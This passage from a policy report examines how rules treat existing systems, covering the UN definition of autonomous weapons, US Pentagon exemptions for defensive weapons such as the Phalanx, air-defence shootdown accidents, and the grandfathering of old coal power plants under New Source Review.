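The French and Italian reasoning is convincing for a missile that a pilot has aimed at a particular tank. It does not support excluding a Phalanx in automatic mode, since nobody aboard has chosen the missile it shoots at. The owners of such guns would need another argument, probably that navies have used them almost entirely against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari confirms that pattern for automated weapons so far, but armed forces can use the guns elsewhere. The US Army took a land-based version of the Phalanx to Iraq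 in the 2000s.

Ireland called the exclusion sentence "a loophole" that would let some problematic systems "slip under the radar". It worried that a person's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels. Brazil and Pakistan had raised the same concern. Other delegates described Brazil's proposal as tying the human choice of target to the time and circumstances of the attack. Germany, which wanted a broad definition, thought this might address worries about excluding fire-and-forget weapons, though the wording might need adjustment.

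Suppose a commander identifies a column of armoured vehicles that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour. After two minutes, the column is at most 1.3 kilometres from where it was identified, within an area of about 5.6 square kilometres. After three hours, it could be 120 kilometres away, and the area is 8,100 times larger. By then, the weapon may have detected a different column, or the same vehicles after their crews have surrendered. The explanation of "specific group" that the chair recorded sets no limit on time or distance, so under it the exclusion could still apply.

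The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the definition the foundation for every later provision and urged states not to narrow it. A weapon outside the definition is exempt from all the later rules, including any its owner could easily have followed. France made a related point in favour of breadth when it told the group that the definition does not determine which weapons states should ban or restrict.

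The ICRC would have the rules account for differences between weapons. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. A weapon sent against the bus might arrive after it has returned to its ordinary route and kill civilians, whereas an incoming missile never becomes a civilian object. A Phalanx that fires only at missiles and warplanes would satisfy this rule, so its owner could keep using it without an exemption.

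### A Phalanx, a missile and a loitering munition

The table applies paragraph 25, as the chair explained it, to three kinds of weapon. The results are predictions, because no court or treaty body has interpreted the paragraph. A fire-and-forget missile guides itself to its target after launch.

| Weapon and use | What people decide beforehand | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx left on automatic | What counts as a threat | Yes |
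| Phalanx switched on against missiles the crew has identified | Which missiles to shoot at | Arguably not, for that attack |
| Missile locked onto a tank before launch | Which tank to hit | No |
| Missile sent to search an area for tanks | What kind of vehicle to hit | Yes |
| Loitering munition sent to find enemy radars | What kind of signal to attack | Yes |
| Loitering munition sent after one identified convoy | Which convoy to attack | Probably not |

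The Phalanx in automatic mode is the clearest case of an old weapon that the definition covers. It is less certain that the definition applies when a crew sees four missiles on its radar and switches on the gun to stop them, because the crew has arguably identified a specific group of targets. But the gun will also fire at a fifth missile that nobody had noticed, and the crew has specified that target only by category.

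The definition covers some uses of fire-and-forget missiles but not others. It doesn't cover a missile that a gunner has locked onto a particular tank, because the gunner chose the target and the missile only follows it. It does cover a missile fired into a valley to search for any tank, because the missile selects the target. Some missiles can be used either way, so their status depends on which mode the gunner chooses.

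The Harpy was built to attack radars. It circles until it detects the kind of signal its operators have specified, then dives at the source. The definition covers the Harpy, which has been in service since the 1990s, because its operators choose only a category of target. The last row shows why Ireland was concerned. A munition that pursues one convoy for hours may have to determine without an operator whether the vehicles below are still the right ones, yet the exclusion probably applies because a person identified the convoy at the start.

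These cases also show a tension within the paragraph. Its opening sentence concerns what a weapon can do, but the exclusion depends on what people decide in a particular attack. The same naval gun could therefore fall inside the definition in one attack and outside it in the next. Rules about use can follow such changes, but rules about testing and design have to apply before anyone knows how a crew will use the weapon. The sensible solution is to apply testing and design rules to every weapon with the listed capability. The chair's statement supports this, since he stressed that a system's capabilities are what matter. New Zealand also wanted states to read the exclusion narrowly, so that it would not exempt weapons from other safeguards.

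### What the rules would require of an old weapon

A navy would lose little if the definition covered its Phalanx guns, at least under the rules in the December draft. That draft prohibited autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and required human judgement and control over the rest. States had to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system could make by itself, and they had to ensure that people could switch it off in time. A short-range gun on a ship, with a crew beside it, already meets most of these conditions. The guns' owners probably want a narrow definition more because of what a later treaty might add than because of these rules.

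Some of the December rules also treated old weapons more lightly without mentioning age. States were to conduct a legal review when they studied, developed, acquired or adopted a weapon, but a navy that bought its guns in the 1980s passed those stages long ago. A separate clause, a modification trigger, called for a review when changes to an existing system had "a significant impact" on how it finds and attacks targets or on its expected effects. A new radar that lets a Phalanx recognise small drones would presumably require one.

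Drafters in Geneva had the same trouble as drafters in Brussels with terms such as "substantially". The chair found these terms unhelpfully ambiguous and used "material" throughout the revision of 3 September instead, though that word is hardly more precise.

The December draft also contained a rule that could have taken existing weapons out of service. States were not to stockpile autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but had to destroy those when they no longer needed them. On 3 September, the chair removed what appears to be the later version of this rule. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The rule would not have affected the Phalanx, which navies can use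 lawfully, but it was the draft's clearest statement that having owned a weapon before the rules existed did not justify keeping it.

### What the Review Conference decided

The report is not legally binding. France and Portugal both reminded the group that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. Before the report was complete, Türkiye stated for the record that it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to future understandings, and that it does not accept that the report creates or expands any legal obligation. Türkiye also understands the rules on human control to permit autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised in advance. A navy could use this interpretation of human control to defend almost everything a Phalanx does.

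Supporters of a treaty hoped the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 would make the text a starting point for negotiations. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress states had made but gave them enough to begin negotiating. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans on these weapons, and that they could reduce harm in war.

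Before the conference, seven countries, including Brazil, Ireland and Austria, proposed starting negotiations. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold favours a treaty and holds both countries responsible for the result.

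States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively.

Because the definition needs consensus, a state that owns ship-defence guns can spend the next two years asking for the exclusion by type that the December draft left open, and can block any agreement that lacks it. States that want those guns covered can also block an agreement, but that would leave them without one. In the meantime, navies may use guns such as the Phalanx in any way the existing law of war allows.

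## US exemptions for defensive weapons, and how those weapons have performed

American forces that use a Phalanx must also follow the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced the 2012 original. It requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons twice, but it exempts the Phalanx and other weapons that defend ships and bases in the same way. The directive doesn't ban any kind of weapon, though news reports often say otherwise. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the revision, told reporters in 2023 that it contains no such ban, according to Breaking Defense, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also corrects the mistake.

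### What the directive requires

The directive uses the usual definition, under which a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself is autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Because the second definition depends on intended use rather than capability, the same hardware can fit either. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones solely because of doctrine and policy.

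Weapons of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also pass realistic tests and a legal review. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so manual control isn't required.

Some autonomous weapons need a senior review as well. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Among other things, they check that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or request instructions. A second review is required before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one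 for research and engineering. By then, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

Four classes of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or mass attack.
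- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

The last three exemptions cover only weapons used against "materiel", meaning equipment. A weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs the review. A fighter aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot aboard, so a weapon used against one can still be exempt.

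This exemption has no cut-off date, so a Phalanx built next year is as exempt as one built in 1980, provided the navy intends to use it in the same way. A weapon's programme team can apparently decide for itself that the weapon is exempt. Pentagon acquisition rules must require a written record of that decision before development and again before the weapon enters service. A working group of officials advises on whether a weapon needs the review, but only on request.

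### Variants and waivers

Under the directive, a variant of a weapon that has already passed the senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. A modified version of a weapon that never went through the review needs one unless its intended use still falls within an exempt class.

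Suppose the US Navy replaces the Phalanx's target-recognition software with a neural network. The gun would stay exempt from senior review because it still defends a crewed ship against sudden attack. The same change to an approved attack drone could require two new reviews. A new algorithm can therefore trigger a review of a weapon that senior officials have already examined, but not of one they have never seen. The Navy would still have to test the gun's new software, because the directive's testing rules apply to exempt weapons too. But it would need the senior review only if it used the gun for a new purpose, such as hunting small boats along an enemy coast. The EU rule for Early's hiring program is nearly the reverse. A significant change in design clearly ends that exemption, but whether a new use does is debatable.

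The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who conduct the reviews. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the senior review but not the general duties to test the weapon and check that it is lawful.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, from a database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. The rule doesn't cover exemptions, so no notice is required when a programme classifies its own weapon as exempt. An earlier act requires annual reports to the defence committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and these reports may cover some exempt weapons.

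### How often officials have used the review

Officials seem to have used the review rarely, at least in its early years. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, asked about this for his book *Army of None* (2018). Frank Kendall, then the under secretary for acquisition and one of the reviewers, answered in 2016 that nothing close to an autonomous lethal weapon had come to him for review.

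Later information is scarce. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any such weapon was under formal assessment. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. There appears to be no public count of reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers.

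A low number could mean that the Pentagon has been cautious and built few weapons that need the review. It could also mean that the exempt classes cover nearly everything it wants to build, or that programme managers label weapons semi-autonomous to avoid the review. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the written records of exemption decisions.

### The revision ordered in 2026

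President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum doesn't say what should happen to the exempt classes. Its general policy is to speed up the military's adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing.

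No revised directive seems to have become public by early December. One may still exist, since the law requires the Pentagon to report changes to the defence committees within 30 days, but not to the public. For now, the 2023 text is the best available guide to the exemptions.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened testing. Horowitz was less worried. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first, though he also wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

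CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for widening the directive's definition to cover software that assigns targets to many weapons at once, because decisions to strike will increasingly be made there. The change would bring more systems under the directive, but not necessarily under the senior review. The exemption for defending bases already extends to "networked defense", so software that directs a base's interceptors might be exempt from that review.

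The exemptions could also cover more weapons without any change in the text. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027. The more uncrewed vehicles the Pentagon deploys, the more supervised weapons it can field to defend them without a senior review.

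### The Coons–Reed bill

In June, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), which would write much of the directive into law. The bill would apparently end the special treatment of exempt weapons. An autonomous weapon that had escaped review under the directive would have to undergo one "as if it had not been deployed". Each approval would last three years, so the Pentagon would have to keep reviewing old weapons. This rule would be stricter for existing systems than anything in the EU AI Act.

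But the bill's exceptions undo most of this. They exempt supervised weapons that engage equipment "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", without requiring, as the directive does, that the weapons defend an inhabited base or a crewed platform. Read literally, the bill would exempt a supervised missile battery that advances with an army into enemy territory and shoots down aircraft there.

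The bill's exception also covers more duties than the directive's. The directive exempts a Phalanx only from the senior review, whereas the bill would also exempt it from the rules on human judgment, monitoring and testing. The directive's rules would still apply, but the Pentagon can rewrite them. A ban on using lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment would remain. The new reviews would probably fall mainly on autonomous jammers and on semi-autonomous weapons that contain AI, because the directive exempts them and the bill doesn't.

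Liang's (2026) *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft of the annual defence act. The House version has less detail and defers more to the Pentagon. Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to include such rules.

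### A study of 28 air defence systems

Exempting supervised defensive weapons makes sense if their long service shows that supervision works. International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined that record in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), published with Drone Wars UK, a group critical of armed drones.

Bode and Watts used public sources to catalogue 28 air defence systems from around the world. They recorded which tasks each system could automate, such as detecting and tracking objects, ranking them as threats, and firing. They then studied a few well-known accidents to see what operators had done. Their method was qualitative, so they did not estimate accident rates or test whether more automated systems failed more often.

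Bode and Watts found that, over decades, militaries had gradually reduced the human role in individual decisions to fire. Operators used to find and judge targets themselves, but now they mostly supervise a computer that does so. This supervision may achieve little for three reasons: operators may not understand how the system reaches its conclusions, may know too little about what is happening around them, and may have only seconds to object. They have less to do than before but are expected to catch the computer's rare errors.

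Official language tends to obscure this change. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. In the usual terminology, which the Congressional Research Service sets out, an operator who selects the targets is "in the loop" and one who can only watch and intervene is "on the loop". The crew of a Phalanx in automatic mode is on the loop, which the directive allows.

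### Four shootdowns

The accidents Bode and Watts discuss include the destruction of two airliners and two friendly aircraft. Investigators found human error in all of them, but automation's role varied widely.

| Aircraft | Main technical problem | Main human or organisational problem | Who or what fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Displays did not show clearly whether an aircraft was climbing | The crew misread its identity and altitude | The crew, on the captain's authority |
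| British Tornado, 2003 | Software classified the aircraft as a missile | An isolated crew had learned to trust the software | The crew |
| American F/A-18, 2003 | The system reported a missile that did not exist | An order made the launchers ready in automatic mode | The computer |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | The launcher's bearings were wrong | The crew had not realigned it and fired without permission | The operator |

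On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that can engage targets automatically, but the crew was not using it that way. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending toward them and sending the signal of a military aircraft, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing and sending a civilian signal.

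The Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and expectation had distorted the crew's reading of its data. But the design was partly to blame, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the crew had to compare successive altitude readings while fighting Iranian gunboats. More automation might have prevented this accident if it had displayed the trend or flagged the contradiction between the data and the crew's reading of it.

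The 2003 accidents fit Bode and Watts's argument much better. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. British investigators found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and, without its usual communications equipment, could not easily check with other units. It accepted the computer's classification and fired, killing both airmen.

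Ten days later, another Patriot unit saw what looked like a ballistic missile. A commander ordered the launchers to be ready in case it was real. The system had been set to automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone deciding at that moment to shoot. It killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army ran the Patriot largely automatically and trained operators to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. With 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, fewer than one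 warning in 200 would be wrong. At that error rate, trusting the software would be reasonable in a heavy missile attack but dangerous in Iraq.

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. An Iranian crew shot it down with a Tor, a short-range air defence system, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees and the airliner seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired without permission.

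Most of that account comes from Iran's government, which was responsible for the shootdown, and a Canadian forensic team found it incomplete. The team also faulted Iranian officials for leaving the airspace open. Nothing in the public record shows that the Tor's software chose the target or fired on its own, so this case is weak evidence about automation. It does show that requiring a human decision offers little protection when the operator has bad data and no one to consult.

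All three systems do the kind of work that the directive exempts, although the Tor is not American. A senior review might have identified the Patriot's broad classification criteria as a problem, since reviewers must ask how a design accounts for risks to things that aren't targets. It would have been less likely to prevent a crew from misaligning a launcher. The exemption's conditions also don't address the danger in Iraq, because they concern what the weapon defends and what it shoots at, not how many friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby.

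### Do exempt weapons set the standard for later ones?

Bode and Watts argue that by using these systems for decades, states have quietly established what counts as acceptable human control. On this view, an exemption for old weapons also lets their weakest feature, the limited control humans have over them, become the norm for new ones.

Each version of the American exemption, enacted or proposed, starts from the weapons that the previous one exempted and covers a few more. The 2012 directive exempted supervised weapons on crewed platforms and at inhabited bases, which was how the military already used them. The 2023 revision added no major new limits, according to another Breaking Defense report, but it extended the exemption to networked defence and to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The Coons–Reed bill would drop the requirement to defend a particular base or platform. The American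 categories may also have influenced the UN definition, whose exclusion for a "specific group" of targets closely resembles the directive's "specific target group".

Other evidence counts against the claim. After the Patriot accidents, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, so old practice can also serve as a warning. The directive has exempted defensive weapons for 14 years and still requires a senior review for offensive autonomous weapons that search for targets. Bode and Watts raised similar concerns about human control in a 2023 study of 24 loitering munitions. But similar problems in two kinds of weapon don't prove that designers or governments copied one from the other.

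The claim therefore seems right for weapons that resemble the exempt ones, because a government that has accepted supervision as enough for a naval gun will find it hard to demand more for a newer gun that does the same job. The evidence that the claim holds for autonomous weapons in general is much weaker.

### The case for the exemption

The best argument for exempting these weapons is that they can save crews' lives. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, but the crew had left it on standby. In January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired a missile that came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. A rule that discouraged navies from buying such guns, or made crews hesitate to switch them on, could cause more deaths than it prevented.

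Crews also have very little time. If a ship's radar is 15 metres above the water and a missile flies at 5 metres, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, it arrives 83 seconds later. A Phalanx fires only over roughly the last 1.5 kilometres, which the missile covers in five seconds. Nobody can assess several missiles separately in that time, so the crew has to make its decision earlier, when it chooses whether to turn on the automatic mode.

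These weapons have mostly targeted missiles, and navies have supervised the Phalanx since 1980. The Defense Science Board judged that in 2003 the Patriot certainly destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably destroyed the ninth. Bode and Watts chose to study accidents, so their cases could not show how often supervision worked or how many attacks automation stopped.

These points justify using automatic modes in emergencies, but they don't fully justify skipping the senior review. That review takes place during development and before a weapon enters service, so it doesn't slow a crew under attack. It does delay weapons and take up officials' time, but the waiver for urgent need already deals with the worst delays. A better reason for the exemption is that reviewers would learn little from examining another copy of a gun they have known for decades. That reason doesn't apply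 to a gun with entirely new targeting software, which the directive also exempts.

Bode and Watts's study can't show whether automation caused operators to lose control. A list of features shows what a system can do, but not how crews use it. Missiles also became faster over the same decades, which would have left operators less time to decide whatever equipment they had. To separate these causes, researchers would need records of many engagements, including successes and near misses, that show which mode the crew chose and how much time it had. Liang reports that the Senate committee's text would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would have to include incidents with exempt weapons.

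## What happened when older laws exempted existing plants, chemicals and devices

American laws have exempted old power plants, chemicals and medical devices since the 1970s, and researchers can study these exemptions much more closely than they can study the Pentagon's. Power companies, for example, have reported their boilers' fuel, equipment and operating hours to the government for decades. Stavins describes an incentive to keep old machines because new ones face stricter rules. A numerical example shows when this incentive increases total harm.

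Suppose an old machine costs 100 a year to run, while a new one costs 95 a year, 80 to run and 15 for its purchase. The owner would replace the old machine. But if a rule adds 10 a year to the cost of new machines only, a new one costs 105 and the owner keeps the old one. The old machine does 3 units of harm a year, and a new one does 1 without the rule or 0.5 with it. The rule therefore leaves harm at 3 units a year, when it would have fallen to 1 without the rule.

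| Rule | Annual cost of old machine | Annual cost of new machine | Owner's choice | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95 | Replace | 1 |
| Adds 10 to new machines only | 100 | 105 | Keep | 3 |
| Adds 3 to new machines only | 100 | 98 | Replace | 0.5 |
| Adds 10 to both | 110 | 105 | Replace | 0.5 |

The rule backfires in the second row because compliance costs more than the 5 a year that the owner would have saved by replacing the old machine. The result reverses when compliance costs less than that, as in the third row, and would also reverse if new machines were more harmful than old ones. An owner whose old machine costs only 90 a year to run keeps it with or without the rule, so the exemption does not delay replacement in that case.

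Owners have different costs, so a rule delays some replacements and not others. With these figures, the rule increases total harm at first only if it stops more than a fifth of planned replacements. If the old machine's running cost rises by 1 every year, its owner replaces it after six years. By then it has done 12 units more harm than a new, unregulated machine would have. The regulated replacement saves 0.5 units a year, so it takes another 24 years to make up the loss.

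For cars, the loss was small and temporary. Stavins describes a 1982 study in which the economist Howard Gruenspecht calculated the effect of stricter emission standards for 1981 models. The standards cut new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years, so people drove old cars for longer. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. He calculated that by 1990 carbon monoxide emissions would be 4.5 percent lower and hydrocarbon emissions 15 percent lower. Coal boilers last much longer than cars, so the early losses from exempting old boilers can continue for decades.

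### How New Source Review treated old power plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited emissions from new power plants. In 1977, Congress added New Source Review, a stricter permit programme for large new sources of pollution, and exempted existing ones. According to Hsu (2006), the reasons included fairness to owners and the cost of refitting.

The permit for a large new coal boiler effectively required a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. Getting a permit for a new coal boiler took 16 months on average between 2002 and 2014. State limits on sulphur applied to many old boilers, but these were usually less strict than the requirements for new ones.

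Congress expected the old plants to close on their own. Senator Howard Baker thought that most of the 200 coal plants then more than 20 years old would shut down within "the next 5 to 20 years". According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), companies had built such plants to last 30 to 40 years, but by the early 1980s they could refurbish an old plant and keep it in regular use. Bialek and colleagues calculate that more than 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

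Varadarajan (2003) attributed about two-thirds of national sulphur dioxide emissions to old sources, mainly coal plants. In 2004, 56 percent of large coal boilers had no equipment to control either sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, according to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006).

Under the programme's modification trigger, an old plant lost its exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions, but routine maintenance didn't count. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, describe the long dispute over what counted as routine maintenance. In 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that Wisconsin Electric's plan to overhaul several coal units went beyond maintenance, and a court agreed in 1990. The agency brought few cases for most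 of the next decade. In November 1999, the government sued seven power companies over work that went back 15 to 20 years, and also acted against the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. The government wanted the plants to install modern controls or close.

The companies protested that the EPA had redefined ordinary repairs as major modifications, but some of the work was hard to describe as ordinary. Documents from the case against Duke Energy, which Bialek and colleagues cite, show that some of Duke's old plants were often or always out of service by the late 1980s. Duke rebuilt parts of their boilers between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

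In its defence, Duke argued that emissions increased only if the hourly rate rose. Suppose an ageing boiler emits one tonne of sulphur dioxide an hour and breaks down so often that it runs only 5,000 hours a year. If a refit lets it run 7,000 hours at the same hourly rate, its annual emissions rise by 40 percent, but Duke's test would not count this as an increase. In 2007, the Supreme Court held that the law did not force the EPA to use the hourly test, in a decision that Rabinowitsh analyses in *Bringing New Source Review Back*.

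The dispute continues in the U.S. Congress, where the proposed *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* would write an hourly test into the statute. Mondaq's *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments* explains that the bill would also exclude projects meant to improve efficiency, safety or reliability, which would cover many refits like Duke's.

In 2003, the EPA issued a rule that would have counted repairs and replacements as routine if they cost no more than 20 percent of the plant's capital cost in one year. An owner could have spent 19 percent a year, nearly the price of a new plant over five years, without losing the exemption. The EPA's Office of Inspector General objected in *New Source Review Rule Change Harms EPA's Ability to Enforce* (2004), which described the damage to cases against coal-fired utilities. A court suspended the rule before it took effect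 and struck it down in 2006.

Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that the Bush administration's policy would have encouraged some useful modernisation, but argue that it would also have discouraged other modernisation. This makes sense if an owner who is allowed to rebuild an old boiler without pollution controls has less reason to build a new one. They also think fairness can't justify an exemption that has no significant limits.

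### Did old plants run longer?

The most recent large study finds that they did. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 draft, compares exempt boilers with boilers subject to New Source Review. Because exempt boilers are also older, a simple comparison would confuse the law's effect with the effect of age. The researchers controlled for age, size and location, and compiled a new record of state sulphur rules to separate out the effects of those rules. The programme's requirements had also differed by a boiler's size and use, which helped isolate the law's effect.

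The exemption reduced a boiler's chance of closing in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a fall from about 4 percent to 1.6 percent. If those rates held for 20 years, 72 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running, compared with 44 without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year.

The same study puts the harm from the additional sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. This figure is much less certain than the effect on closures. The 2022 draft put it at up to $65 billion, even though it estimated smaller effects on closures and operating hours. The figure is also uncertain because sulphur permits were traded nationally under a cap on total emissions, which covered the largest coal plants from 1995 and most others later. An exempt boiler's extra emissions may therefore partly have replaced emissions elsewhere.

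Earlier studies agree more about the age of plants than about pollution. Stavins cites work by Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue, who found that regulation had made generating plants 22 percent older between 1969 and 1983 but had mostly not affected emissions. This may be because coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so newer plants weren't necessarily cleaner. Michael Maloney and Gordon Brady, using different data, concluded that delayed retirement had harmed the environment. In commercial printing and paint manufacturing, Arik Levinson found no significant effect even on the age of facilities.

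*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) helps to explain how plants can get older without pollution getting worse. Heutel built a model in which owners choose each year whether to scrap a boiler, what kind to replace it with, and whether to buy cleaner coal or a scrubber. He fitted the model to records of about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, 87 percent of which were exempt from the 1970 standards at the start, and then changed the rules in the model.

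When he made the standard for new boilers 10 percent stricter, fewer owners replaced their old ones, as the simple theory predicts. Yet sulphur dioxide emissions were 10 percent lower after ten years. Nearly all the replacements that owners abandoned would have been new coal boilers, so the country ended up with fewer coal boilers in total. The machine example doesn't allow for this, because its owner can buy only one kind of replacement.

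In Heutel's simulation, ending the exemption altogether had the largest effect. No government has tried this. About 350 additional boilers would have closed in the first year, and by 1995 emissions would have been 60 percent lower than with the exemption. The 60 percent figure reflects both earlier closures and a much stricter policy for most of the industry, so it measures more than the incentive to keep old machines. Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, doubts that regulating existing plants as critics wanted would have worked.

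Bushnell and Wolfram's results on closures are mixed. Plants in areas with strict rules for new sources were more likely to close than plants elsewhere, although an exemption should make closure less likely. But they were much less likely to close if the neighbouring areas were also strict. Their owners then had nowhere nearby to build a replacement under milder rules, which made the old plant's exemption more valuable.

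The studies give good evidence that New Source Review kept coal plants open. The country clearly had more pollution than if old plants had also needed to comply, but the studies don't show whether it had more than it would have had with no rule for new plants.

### Did the modification trigger stop useful repairs?

Power companies said the Clean Air Act's exemption for existing plants discouraged efficiency upgrades, because a plant could lose the exemption if it made a major modification. They often cited Detroit Edison, which in 2000 wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a design that used less fuel. The EPA ruled that this was a major modification, and the company eventually agreed not to run the plant harder than before.

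Bushnell and Wolfram used the EPA's change of policy in the late 1990s to find out how common such cases were. After the change, coal plants without scrubbers faced a serious risk of having to buy one, while plants that already had scrubbers had little to lose. If the trigger discouraged repairs, spending at the plants without scrubbers should have fallen relative to spending at the plants with them.

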